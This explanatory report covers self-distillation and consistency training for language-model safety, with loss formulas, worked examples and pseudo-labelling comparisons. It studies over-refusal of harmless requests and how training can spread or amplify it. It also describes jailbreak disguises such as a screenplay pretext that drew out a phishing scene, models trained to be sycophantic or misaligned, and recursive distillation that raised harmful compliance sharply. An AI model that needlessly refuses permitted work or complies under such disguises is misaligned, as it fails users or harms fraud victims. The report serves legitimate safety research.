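# When self-distillation of safety behaviour entrenches the teacher's own mistakes

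## How a model is trained to copy its own behaviour into another context

Self-distillation trains a language model on material that the model, or a copy of it, produced. Developers use it to carry good behaviour from one kind of prompt into another. Safety is an obvious application, because models often respond safely to one wording of a request and unsafely to another. For example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, refuses when a user asks outright for a phishing script that tricks people into giving away personal information. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives a disguised version of the same request, in which the user claims to be working on a screenplay for a film festival and asks for the scene where the scammer first contacts a victim. A version of Qwen3-8B that had already been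 trained to resist such disguises, known as jailbreaks, wrote the scene, with a victim named Maria and a caller ID reading "Bank of America".

The model already responded suitably to the phishing request, but only when the request was worded plainly. Self-distillation turns that response into training material. Developers record the behaviour they want from one copy of the model, the teacher, in the source context, which here is the plain prompt. They train another copy, the student, to behave the same way in the target context, which here is the film scene. Both copies start with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the training signal comes from the difference between their prompts.

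Unless developers add a check, the student learns from the teacher's bad responses as well as its good ones. The teacher may answer a factual question wrongly, or it may be prone to over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it may refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer.

### The basic recipe

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the simplest form of the procedure. They took harmful instructions from HarmBench, a public set of requests for testing whether models refuse. They then wrapped each instruction in several disguises, which asked the model to play a role, added adversarial text before or after the request, or hid the request in a long list of harmless ones. They ran the model on both the clean and wrapped prompts, and kept a pair only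 if the model refused the clean prompt and fulfilled the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. They fine-tuned the model for one pass over these examples, training it to answer each wrapped prompt with the refusal it had given to the clean one.

The recorded refusal is a pseudo-label, a training target that comes from a model and not from a person or a checked answer. The student learns it through the standard loss for this kind of training, cross-entropy. Write x′ for the wrapped prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the recorded response, and p for the probability that the student assigns to a token given everything before it:

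cross-entropy = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is large when the student gives the recorded tokens low probability. If the refusal opens with "I" and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2 after the film-festival prompt, that token adds −log 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training changes the weights so that the recorded refusal becomes the likely response to the disguised request, whether or not refusing was right, because the loss has no term for that.

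The recipe checks quality only when pairs are selected. Irpan and colleagues point out that without their filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe, because a teacher that fulfils a plain harmful request would pass that behaviour on. The filter removes cases in which the teacher complied when it should have refused, but it would let through a refusal of a borderline request that deserved an answer.

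### Three things a student can copy

The recipe above is bias-augmented consistency training. Consistency training covers methods that train a model to respond similarly to related prompts, using its own outputs or activations as the target. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed this version for a different fault, the tendency of a model to argue for whichever answer the user appears to favour. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, neutrally worded multiple-choice questions and recorded its reasoning. Then they added a hint to each question that a particular answer was correct, and trained the model to give its neutral reasoning anyway. They chose the hinted answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

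Chua and colleagues never checked whether the neutral reasoning was correct. They count this as an advantage because the method then works where nobody can supply correct reasoning, but it also means that wrong answers to neutral questions enter the training set and are treated the same as right ones. They also trained a control model on neutral prompts with neutral answers, to test whether pairing two contexts mattered or whether any further training on the model's own text would have the same effect. Before training, hints of the kind used in training made the model give the hinted wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. The increase was 16 points in the control model and 3 points after consistency training, so most of the improvement came from carrying responses across contexts.

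Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, leaves the response out altogether. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, and these activations determine what the model will write. The student learns to produce the same activations on the wrapped prompt as the original model produced on the clean one. With h for the student's activations, h₀ for those of the original model, x for the clean prompt, t for the token position and l for the layer, the loss is

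average over t and l of ‖h(x′, t, l) − h₀(x, t, l)‖²

that is, the mean squared distance between the two sets of activations. The clean activations stay fixed, so training moves only the student. The two prompts have different lengths, and the comparison covers only the stretch of text with which both end. In the prompt "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?", that stretch is the arithmetic question. An early attempt to match activations at every position made training unstable. The restriction costs something when a jailbreak adds its text at the end of a request, because the shared ending can then shrink to a single end-of-text token.

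A preliminary test had suggested that this would work. The researchers recorded activations on clean prompts and pasted them into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while it processed prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the pasted activations. Activation consistency training is meant to build the same effect into the weights. It appears to work differently from training on fixed responses, which moved the activations for the clean and wrong-answer prompts further apart. Training on activations, in turn, barely lowered the cross-entropy of the recorded responses.

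On-policy self-distillation copies the teacher's token probabilities. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it generates during training, in place of a fixed set of responses. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, break it into steps. The student first writes a response to its own prompt. The teacher writes nothing: it takes the student's response and computes, at each position, how probable it would have considered every possible next token, given the teacher's prompt and the student's text so far. A loss then measures the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each position, and training adjusts the student to reduce it. In the version that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, proposed, the loss is

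average over the student's responses y of Σₜ D( q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here q stands for the teacher's probabilities with the source prompt x, p for the student's with the target prompt x′, and D for a measure of the distance between them. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Suppose the teacher, q, gives 90% to a word that opens a refusal and 10% to one that opens the film scene, while the student, p, gives them 20% and 80%. KL(q ‖ p) is then about 1.15. The measure is not symmetric, and KL(p ‖ q) is about 1.36. Forward KL, which puts the teacher first, pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL pushes it to concentrate on one of the teacher's likely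 ways of responding. Zhao and colleagues used forward KL in their main experiments. Han and colleagues, who adapted the method to jailbreaks, used a reverse form computed only on the token the student wrote. It subtracts the log of the teacher's probability for that token from the log of the student's. In the example, a student that opens the film scene gets a penalty of about 2.1 for that word.

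When the recorded responses are random samples from the teacher, their average cross-entropy equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Fixed-response training and distillation with forward KL therefore have the same goal, a student that responds to x′ as the teacher responds to x, but they compare the student and teacher on different text. A recorded refusal starts with words of refusal, so fixed-response training never covers what the student does halfway through a compliant answer. In on-policy training, if the student starts to write the scene with Maria, the teacher evaluates those sentences with the plain phishing request in its prompt and can push the student back towards a refusal.

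Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) formalise this argument in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, proving that two models can have the same loss on fixed responses even though one always returns to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof treats the model's behaviour after each piece of text as independent of its behaviour elsewhere. In a real network the same weights serve every case, so some ability to recover may carry over without direct training. But *EOPSA* (2026), which also studies on-policy safety training, reports that the teacher's guidance breaks down late in a response when the student's text up to that point is unsafe. The teacher has to continue that text too, which may make its own predictions less safe.

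Adversarial self-distillation shows how many safeguards a full version of the method can need. At each round of training, Akhondzadeh and colleagues generate new attacks against the current student. They exclude harmful requests that the teacher fulfils even when they are stated plainly, and apply the safety loss only to student responses that a judge model rates as harmful. A second loss uses ordinary harmless prompts, given to teacher and student in the same form, to keep the student close to its starting behaviour. This protects helpful answers as well as any needless refusals that the starting model already gives to those prompts. At the end of the round, the student becomes the next teacher.

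### When the source context contains an instruction to refuse

The methods so far depend on a model that refuses the plain request. Some models don't, particularly after heavy training in step-by-step reasoning, which can weaken earlier safety training, so developers add an instruction to the teacher's prompt. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put this instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal that it might not have written otherwise. A guard model, which is a separate classifier, discards responses it judges harmful. The student trains with cross-entropy on the remaining responses, and its prompts omit the instruction. The model answers harmless requests normally, and the answers that pass the same guard model join the training set.

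Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use the same idea with token probabilities. Their teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives an instruction that encourages refusal when the request is harmful and one that encourages helpfulness when it is harmless. The student receives neither instruction. The loss is broadly the one Zhao and colleagues use, summed over both groups of requests, but in practice Fu and colleagues mix forward and reverse KL in equal parts. A weak instruction leaves the teacher little safer than the student, so they wrote thirty candidates and measured the "teacher flip rate", which is the share of harmful requests for which an instruction changes the frozen model's response from unsafe to safe. Three candidates used in training had flip rates from 9% to 78%, and the models trained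 with higher-rate instructions were less harmful.

An instruction of this sort is privileged information: it appears in the teacher's prompt but never in the student's. The student must learn to respond as the teacher does without seeing the instruction. Han and colleagues call this kind of task compression. In their example, the teacher's prompt states that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the student has to mention the danger when a parent asks for a snack recipe. They use the term invariance for tasks like the film-festival case, in which the student's prompt contains extra text that it must learn to ignore.

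Unlike the tomato warning, the instruction to refuse gives the teacher a judgement but no facts. In both ThinkSafe and the method of Fu and colleagues, that judgement comes from the labels in SafeChain, a training set that sorts requests into harmful and harmless. If a harmless request were labelled harmful, the teacher would be instructed to refuse it, and could produce an error that the same model would not have made from the request alone.

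### From context distillation to consistency training

The idea grew out of a practical problem with long prompts, which take up space and computing time at every use. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, improved a model's behaviour on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Fine-tuning a model on the text of such a prompt does not have the same effect as giving it the prompt. For example, a model that has read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list becomes more likely to produce such lists.

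Askell and colleagues trained a model, without a prompt, to match the predictions it made with one, a method they called context distillation. The loss is KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X)), where C is the prompt, p₀ the original model, p the student and X a piece of text. The text came from a large general corpus rather than from the prompted model's own answers, so the student learned to copy the prompted model's predictions about other people's writing.

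Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, switched to training the student on text that the teacher generates, and they distilled more kinds of context, including task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In ordinary distillation, a small model learns from the difference between its weights and a larger model's, whereas in context distillation the teacher and student start with the same weights and only their prompts differ. In one experiment, the teacher, with full instructions, scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student, without instructions, scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 afterwards. They treat the teacher's score as a general upper bound on the student's, except when a student learns from several teacher prompts at once. They also mention a recursive variant from earlier work in which the student becomes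 the teacher for the next round.

Meta used the technique for safety in a released model a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the model responded to prompts that began with a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". Developers then removed the sentence from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its responses. They used scores from a reward model, which rates how safe a response is, to decide whether to include each distilled response.

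From 2024 on, consistency training changed how the source and target prompts differed. The source could now be an ordinary question, with a user's hint or a jailbreak in the target. In January 2026 Zhao and colleagues introduced on-policy self-distillation for mathematics, with a teacher whose prompt contained the solution to the problem. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) followed in February and combined on-policy training with the older aim of absorbing a prompt into the weights. The safety versions described above appeared during the year, and by August Robert and Qader had counted more than two hundred on-policy self-distillation works across all fields.

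### Why developers use it

Self-distillation is attractive partly because developers can get the training responses just by running the model. A conventional safety dataset pairs each difficult prompt with a response from a person or a stronger model, and developers need more of these pairs for each new kind of jailbreak. With self-distillation, they need prompts, a way to disguise them and a filter, though Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still choose all three.

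Another advantage is that the targets stay current. Irpan and colleagues distinguish two ways a stored dataset goes out of date. The developer may change its rules on what the model should refuse, so that old responses teach an old policy. Or the responses may come from an older, weaker model, and training on them may make the new model less capable. Targets the model has just produced avoid both problems, though they also reflect any mistakes it makes at the time. The evidence on the second problem is mixed. Training newer models on sycophancy data from GPT-3.5-Turbo gave worse results than training on fresh targets in almost every comparison. On jailbreaks, where the old responses came from models only one generation back, they sometimes worked as well as fresh ones or better.

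The third reason is to preserve the model's other abilities. Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax, and one suspected cause is that the training text differs from anything the model would write itself. Lee and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. Let α be the share of the original model's responses to a prompt that pass the safety filter. For any set of training targets r made up only of responses that pass,

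KL(r ‖ p₀) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p₀⁺)

where p₀ is the original model and p₀⁺ is the same model restricted to its accepted responses. The first term is the unavoidable cost of becoming safer on that prompt. The second is zero only if the targets follow the model's own accepted responses, so another model's text nearly always requires a larger change. The instruction to refuse adds some distortion of its own, which Lee and colleagues bound but cannot rule out.

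A smaller change in this sense need not mean a smaller loss of ability, and the test results are more mixed than the formula suggests. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model Lee and colleagues tested, averaged 45.0 over four reasoning tests before safety training. Its average fell to 44.0 after training on its own responses and to 39.9 after training on responses from a much larger model. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, the reasoning score was slightly higher after training on one dataset built with a larger model (65.0) than after training on self-generated data (64.4). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) provides support from outside safety, in experiments that taught models the contents of new documents. Ordinary fine-tuning on the documents lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by more than 25 points,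 while context distillation lowered it by less than 5.

Training a model on its own text is not enough by itself to preserve its abilities, however. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on fixed refusals of its own, its scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following fell to single digits. The on-policy version kept a substantial part of those abilities, which they attribute to training on text the student currently produces. This method requires the student to generate new responses and the teacher to evaluate them at every step. ThinkSafe generates its dataset only once, and its developers defend fixed responses mainly on the grounds that they require less computation.

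## What it means for a mistake to be copied, spread, amplified or entrenched

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a process on a computer, and after self-distillation it also refuses when a character in a film script asks. Researchers might say that training has copied, spread, amplified or entrenched the refusal, but they use these words loosely. The definitions below are this report's own.

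Copying means that the student repeats the teacher's error on the same request. Spread means that an error appears in a context that lacked it before training. Amplification means that the student's error rate exceeds the teacher's by more than a stated margin. Entrenchment means that an error is harder to correct after training than it was before. These can overlap. The refusal in the film script is a copy, because the teacher refuses the same question, and it has also spread if the model answered the question in script form before training. Detecting amplification requires error rates over many requests, and entrenchment can be seen only when someone tries to remove the error.

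### Telling a copy from a coincidence

Copying is hard to establish because the teacher and student begin as the same model and would share many errors even without distillation. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) therefore compare the student with control models that never learned from the teacher. They count how often the student repeats the teacher's wrong answers and subtract the figure for a control. They do the same for the teacher's correct answers.

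For over-refusal, the model before training can serve as a control. If the teacher refuses 80 harmless requests and the student refuses 72 of them in the target context, the student repeats 90% of the teacher's errors. If the model already refused 16 of the 80 in that context before training, it repeated 20% of them then, and training accounts for the other 70 percentage points. A second control, like the one Chua and colleagues used, would receive the same amount of further training but without paired contexts.

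In one of their tests on image classifiers, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by about 12 points, far more than it raised agreement with the right ones. This may be partly because any accurate control already agrees with the teacher where the teacher is right, which leaves less room for an increase. In other tests, the student resembled the teacher barely more than the controls did. Their students also started from untrained weights and saw the correct labels, so we can infer little from these numbers about a language model that copies its own refusals, but the method of counting agreement on right and wrong answers separately still applies.

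A student does not always copy its teacher's errors. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher altered to give strong refusal signals refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student trained on its probabilities did not over-refuse.

### Measuring amplification

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, who tested consistency training on models with planted flaws, define the risk of misbehaviour as

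Risk(θ; A, D, M) = E over x in D of P( M(Y_A(x)) = 1 | x )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D for a collection of prompts and A for the procedure that produces a response Y_A(x) to the prompt x. M equals 1 if the response is misaligned and 0 if it is not. The risk is therefore the average probability of a bad response. A consistency procedure "ct" amplifies the misbehaviour if

Risk(θ; A_ct, D, M) − Risk(θ; A_base, D, M) > ε

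where "base" means ordinary sampling from the model before consistency training, and ε is the margin. Africa and Mani set ε at 5 percentage points in their main comparison. If the risk falls by more than ε, the procedure suppresses the misbehaviour.

Their baseline is the model's own earlier behaviour. The convention adopted here keeps the formula and the margin but uses the teacher as the baseline:

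Risk(student in the target context) − Risk(original teacher in the source context) > ε

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, each in two forms, plainly (the source context) and inside a film script (the target context). Asked plainly, the model fulfils 20 of the harmful requests and refuses 80 of the harmless ones. Inside the script it is more willing to answer both kinds, so it fulfils 300 of the harmful requests but refuses only 20 of the harmless ones.

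| | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, source context | 20 | 80 |
| Model before training, target context | 300 | 20 |
| Student, target context: perfect copy | 20 | 80 |
| Student, target context: amplified over-refusal | 20 | 150 |

A student that copies the teacher perfectly fulfils 20 harmful requests in the film script and refuses 80 harmless ones. The attack success rate drops from 30% to 2%, as the developers wanted, but over-refusal in the target context quadruples from 2% to 8%. At least 60 of the 80 refusals are new to the film script, so they have spread. Over-refusal also counts as amplified relative to the model's earlier behaviour, because it has risen by 6 percentage points, but it only matches the teacher's unchanged rate. A developer who wanted to reduce it would have to improve the teacher or leave its bad refusals out of the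 training data.

In the last row, the student refuses 150 harmless requests, 7 points more than the teacher, so this is amplification by either measure. Improving the teacher's behaviour on plain requests would not be enough to prevent it, because the student refuses at least 70 requests that the teacher did not.

The filter that Irpan and colleagues used suggests how this could happen. In this example, it would keep only the 280 to 300 harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly but fulfils in a film script, so every training pair would end in a refusal. The student would never see a harmless request in a film script, and could learn to refuse requests in that form. Irpan and colleagues note that developers normally add harmless requests that look harmful, with proper answers. Their study left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

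Whether the perfect copy is better than the untrained model depends on what share of requests are harmful. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless film-script requests, total errors fall from 320 to 100. If only one film-script request in a hundred were harmful, the untrained model would make about 228 errors in 10,000 requests and the perfect copy about 794. Fulfilling a request for a phishing script may do much more damage than a needless refusal, so the totals alone can't show which model is better. But when harmful requests are this rare, a developer who reports only the attack success rate leaves out most of the errors.

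A fixed margin also has to be larger than the noise in the measurement. With 1,000 harmless requests per context, the standard error of the difference between 8% and 15% is about 1.4 points, if the two samples are independent. With 100 requests it is about 4.5 points, and chance alone could push a faithful copy past the margin. Irpan and colleagues measured over-refusal on two sets of prompts, one of 86 and one of 105. A fixed margin can also miss increases in rare errors. A rise from 1% to 4% is within a 5-point margin, even though the error has become four times as common.

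### Why an error that persists may not be entrenched

Africa and Mani use "entrench" in their title, but their main results compare rates of misbehaviour before and after consistency training. An error can become more common and still be easy to remove. To test for entrenchment, researchers would have to apply the same correction to copies of the model from before and after self-distillation, and compare how much the error rate falls in each.

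Tang and Yen (2026) come close to such a test in *Imprinting*, though they studied ordinary distillation between different models. They made a version of Qwen3-32B that was more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, then had both it and the original model answer reasoning and knowledge questions unrelated to safety. They trained smaller models on the correct answers. In test scenarios, the students of the harm-accepting teacher chose to avoid harm less often than the students of the original. Finally, they trained both groups of students further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses.

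Correction raised harm avoidance from 28% to 66% in the Granite-4.1-8B (an IBM model) student trained by the harm-accepting teacher, and from 45% to 73% in the one trained by the original teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the increases were from 31% to 39% and from 46% to 52%. A gap between the students remained after correction, so the effect persisted. But the students of the harm-accepting teacher improved more, so these results don't suggest that the effect was harder to correct. The comparison is imperfect because a student that starts lower has more room to improve. When Tang and Yen used preference pairs written for this particular trade-off, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher gained slightly less than its counterpart, 7.9 points against 8.4.

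More training on a behaviour does not necessarily entrench it more deeply either. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to revert to what they learned in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, when later training disturbs them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a result from that work in which models with more alignment training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad examples. If refusals learned through self-distillation follow the same pattern, heavy training could make over-refusal both more frequent and easier to undo.

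Whether a mistake counts as entrenched also depends on the kind of correction tried. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tests whether a legitimate operator, such as a company that builds a product on the model, can override a trained decision with an instruction. Some decisions persisted despite the instruction, and in some conditions fine-tuning made them harder to override. A claim of entrenchment should therefore specify which correction failed, because a refusal that persists despite an instruction might still be removed by training on a few hundred examples.

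### The argument for self-distillation

The case for copying safety behaviour from one context into another has three premises:

1. The teacher behaves well in the source context.
2. The source and target contexts differ only in ways that should not matter to the response.
3. Training carries over only the intended behaviour.

If all three hold, the student will behave well in the target context. Developers state the first two fairly openly. Han and colleagues, for example, describe pairs of prompts that "differ only along a dimension the model ought to be invariant to", and they list the teacher's reliability among the limits of their method. Developers usually leave the third for tests of the finished model.

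The first premise fails if the teacher behaves badly, which is why Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that the method can make a model consistently unsafe. Something similar may have happened in Africa and Mani's experiments, where consistency training made sycophantic models more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite effect, and Africa and Mani suggest that the difference lies in the teachers. Irpan and colleagues started with normally trained models, which rarely flatter the user when asked a plain question. Africa and Mani started with models in which sycophancy had been planted, so the responses to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. This explanation has a weakness, because one of the plain prompts asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no opinion to agree with. Still, a filter that checks only for harmful content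 would not catch a sycophantic teacher.

The second premise fails when the added text contains something the model ought to use. Africa and Mani trained models on pairs of financial questions. In one version, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to do anything with it or leave it in a savings account. The other adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. The training was meant to stop this sentence from drawing out reckless advice, but a financial adviser should also take a person's risk tolerance into account. A student that completely ignores the sentence gives the same advice to two people who asked for different things. That advice may be right for an emergency fund but wrong for other savings.

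The same doubt applies to the film-festival request, where the student that Han and colleagues trained refuses to write the scene. The refusal is a success if the film is a pretext, but over-refusal if the user really is writing a screenplay about fraud. *FalseReject* (2025) argues that many controversial requests have both a safe and an unsafe reading, and that a model should answer the safe one and explain its concerns about the other. Training a model to ignore context makes this harder.

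The problem is older than language models. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that deep networks can be both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines the conflict between these two faults and describes small changes that alter an input's correct label but not the classifier's answer. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk that their models might learn to ignore too much. They saw only a small effect on instruction-following but do not consider their tests exhaustive.

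Self-distillation may make a model less safe even when the teacher behaves well and the difference between prompts is harmless. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) took twenty harmful requests that their models refused or answered safely. They added a fixed cue to the teacher's prompt, such as the single word "Excellent", and trained the student to respond in the same way without it. After each update the student became the next teacher. On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, the share fulfilled rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B.

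These are peak figures, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the stage of training at which the models scored worst for safety. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not raise compliance, and randomly generated harmless prompts did not produce the effect in early trials. The cue "Excellent" had not made the original models more compliant when it appeared in the prompt, and their first responses to the training requests were safe. The models therefore became far more harmful than the original teacher without having an unsafe response to copy at the start. Comparing each student with its immediate teacher could miss this, because many small increases, each below a 5-point margin, can add up to more than 60 points.

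## Why training on one's own labels can confirm errors

Image-recognition researchers met this problem years before anyone used self-distillation for safety. Labelled photographs are expensive and unlabelled ones are nearly free, so they trained a network on a few labelled images, had it guess the labels of the rest, and then trained it further on those guesses. In this method, called pseudo-labelling, the guesses play the same part as the recorded refusals described earlier. When a guess is wrong, the network learns the wrong label. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting failure, known as confirmation bias, in which the network grows more confident in its incorrect predictions and then tends to resist change. The name comes from psychology, but in a network the effect follows from the formula used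 to train it.

### How a target moves a prediction

A classifier gives each possible label v a score z_v, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Let q_v be the probability that the training target assigns to label v. The cross-entropy loss is −Σᵥ q_v log p_v. Since log p_v equals z_v − log Σᵤ exp(z_u), and the target probabilities add up to 1, the loss is also

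L = −Σᵥ q_v z_v + log Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Differentiating with respect to a single score gives

∂L/∂z_v = p_v − q_v

which is the predicted probability minus the target. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a label's score rises when the model gives it less probability than the target does, and falls when the model gives it more. Robert and Qader derive the same expression for on-policy self-distillation with forward KL, where it is the student's probability for a token minus the teacher's.

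Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog. If the training target is the network's own full set of probabilities, the gradients for both scores are zero and the scores don't change. If the target is only its top choice, "cat", the gradients are −0.4 for cat and +0.4 for dog. Subtracting these gradients from the scores raises the probability of "cat" from 60% to 77%. The arithmetic would be the same if the photograph showed a cat, but then the change would be an improvement.

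A third option is to draw the label at random from the network's own probabilities. The label is then "cat" 60% of the time, so the average gradient is zero. Individual draws still change the network, however, and over many rounds a label that happens not to be drawn loses probability and becomes less likely to be drawn later. Robert and Qader describe a similar process, from work by Shumailov and colleagues, in which models retrained on their own output lose rare but valid outputs first.

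The same arithmetic shows one simple way self-training can entrench a mistake. Suppose someone later supplies the true label, "dog". If the network still gives "cat" 60%, one full step is enough to make "dog" the likelier label. If pseudo-labels have already raised "cat" to 99%, it takes three. The true label produces a larger gradient when the network is confidently wrong, but the scores also have to change much more.

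### Applying this to refusals

When the source and target contexts differ, the teacher and student assign different probabilities, so training changes the student even if the targets are the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 70% of the time when asked plainly (the teacher's context) and 20% of the time inside a film script (the student's context). If we treat refusing as a single choice, the gradient on the student's score for refusing is 0.2 − 0.7, or −0.5. Training raises the score until the student also refuses 70% of the time, where the gradient is zero. If the target is instead the teacher's more likely response, the gradient starts at −0.8 and is still −0.3 when the student reaches 70%, so training keeps raising the refusal rate towards 100%.

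The table shows the refusal rate the student would reach with each kind of target if training ran to completion. The last column covers a second request, which the teacher refuses 30% of the time.

| Training target | Teacher refuses 70% | Teacher refuses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 70% | 30% |
| Many random samples | 70% | 30% |
| Likeliest response only (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| Random samples, refusals only | 100% | 100% |

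Suppose the teacher refuses one harmless request 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Training on its most likely response to each entrenches the first mistake and corrects the second. Keeping only refusals makes both worse, because although the second request enters the training set less often, its target is always a refusal. The filter that Irpan and colleagues used has this effect, though on clearly harmful requests a 100% refusal rate is the aim.

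In practice the differences are less sharp. Developers often record only one response per request, and repeated training on it would pull the student's refusal rate for that request towards 0% or 100%. Random samples therefore preserve the teacher's rate only as an average over many similar requests. Developers may also sample at a reduced "temperature", which makes likely tokens even likelier. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a single token decides whether the teacher refuses, this raises a 70% chance of refusal to 84%. A student that copied these samples perfectly would refuse 14 percentage points more often than the teacher does at a temperature of 1, which would count as amplification even against the stricter baseline, the teacher's own rate.

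### Confirmation bias in image classification

Arazo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. In their hardest test, they kept the labels of 500 images, or 1%. The network first trained on only the labelled images for ten epochs, or passes through the data. It then trained on all the images in batches of 100, with an average of about one true label and 99 pseudo-labels per batch. At the end of each of these later epochs, its latest predictions replaced the old pseudo-labels.

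These pseudo-labels were full probabilities, which by the argument above should barely change the network. But the loss also penalised spread-out predictions. Arazo and colleagues added this penalty because a network with so little guidance can get stuck on vague answers. The penalty pushes predictions towards certainty, much as greedy targets do. A developer who distils full probabilities may therefore still get sharpening if another part of the training favours confident outputs.

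The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, so the network seldom trains towards certainty. The second puts at least 16 images with true labels in every batch, repeating them as needed. The table gives the share of validation images that the network misclassified.

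| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels and no remedy, the network was wrong more than half the time. A network trained on only the 500 labelled images misclassified 43.6% of a separate test set. The comparison is rough because the two runs differed in other ways, but it suggests that training on tens of thousands of self-labelled images made the network worse. Arazo and colleagues also found that the certainty of its wrong predictions rose steeply during training, and that both remedies reduced it.

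Raising the minimum number of true labels per batch from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.7% to 19.4%, perhaps because the network was then trained on the same few labelled images too often. The remedies' effect also depended on the network's design. In a different network, the two together left an error of 29.5%. Arazo and colleagues attribute this to stronger confirmation bias, saying the network failed to learn the labelled images properly and fitted the wrong pseudo-labels. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training and varying the colours of the images reduced the error to 10.9%.

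In safety training, the closest equivalent to the second remedy would be to reserve a fixed share of each batch for harmless requests whose answers someone has checked.

### Thresholds and responsive teachers

Another early remedy was to use only confident pseudo-labels. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, write the loss for one unlabelled image as

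−1(z > t) log p(ŷ)

Here ŷ is the pseudo-label, z is the model's confidence in it, and t is the threshold. The term 1(z > t) equals 1 if the confidence exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so low-confidence images do not affect training. FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, set t at 0.95. Its design closely resembles consistency training for safety, because it labels a lightly altered image and trains the network to give the same label to a heavily altered version.

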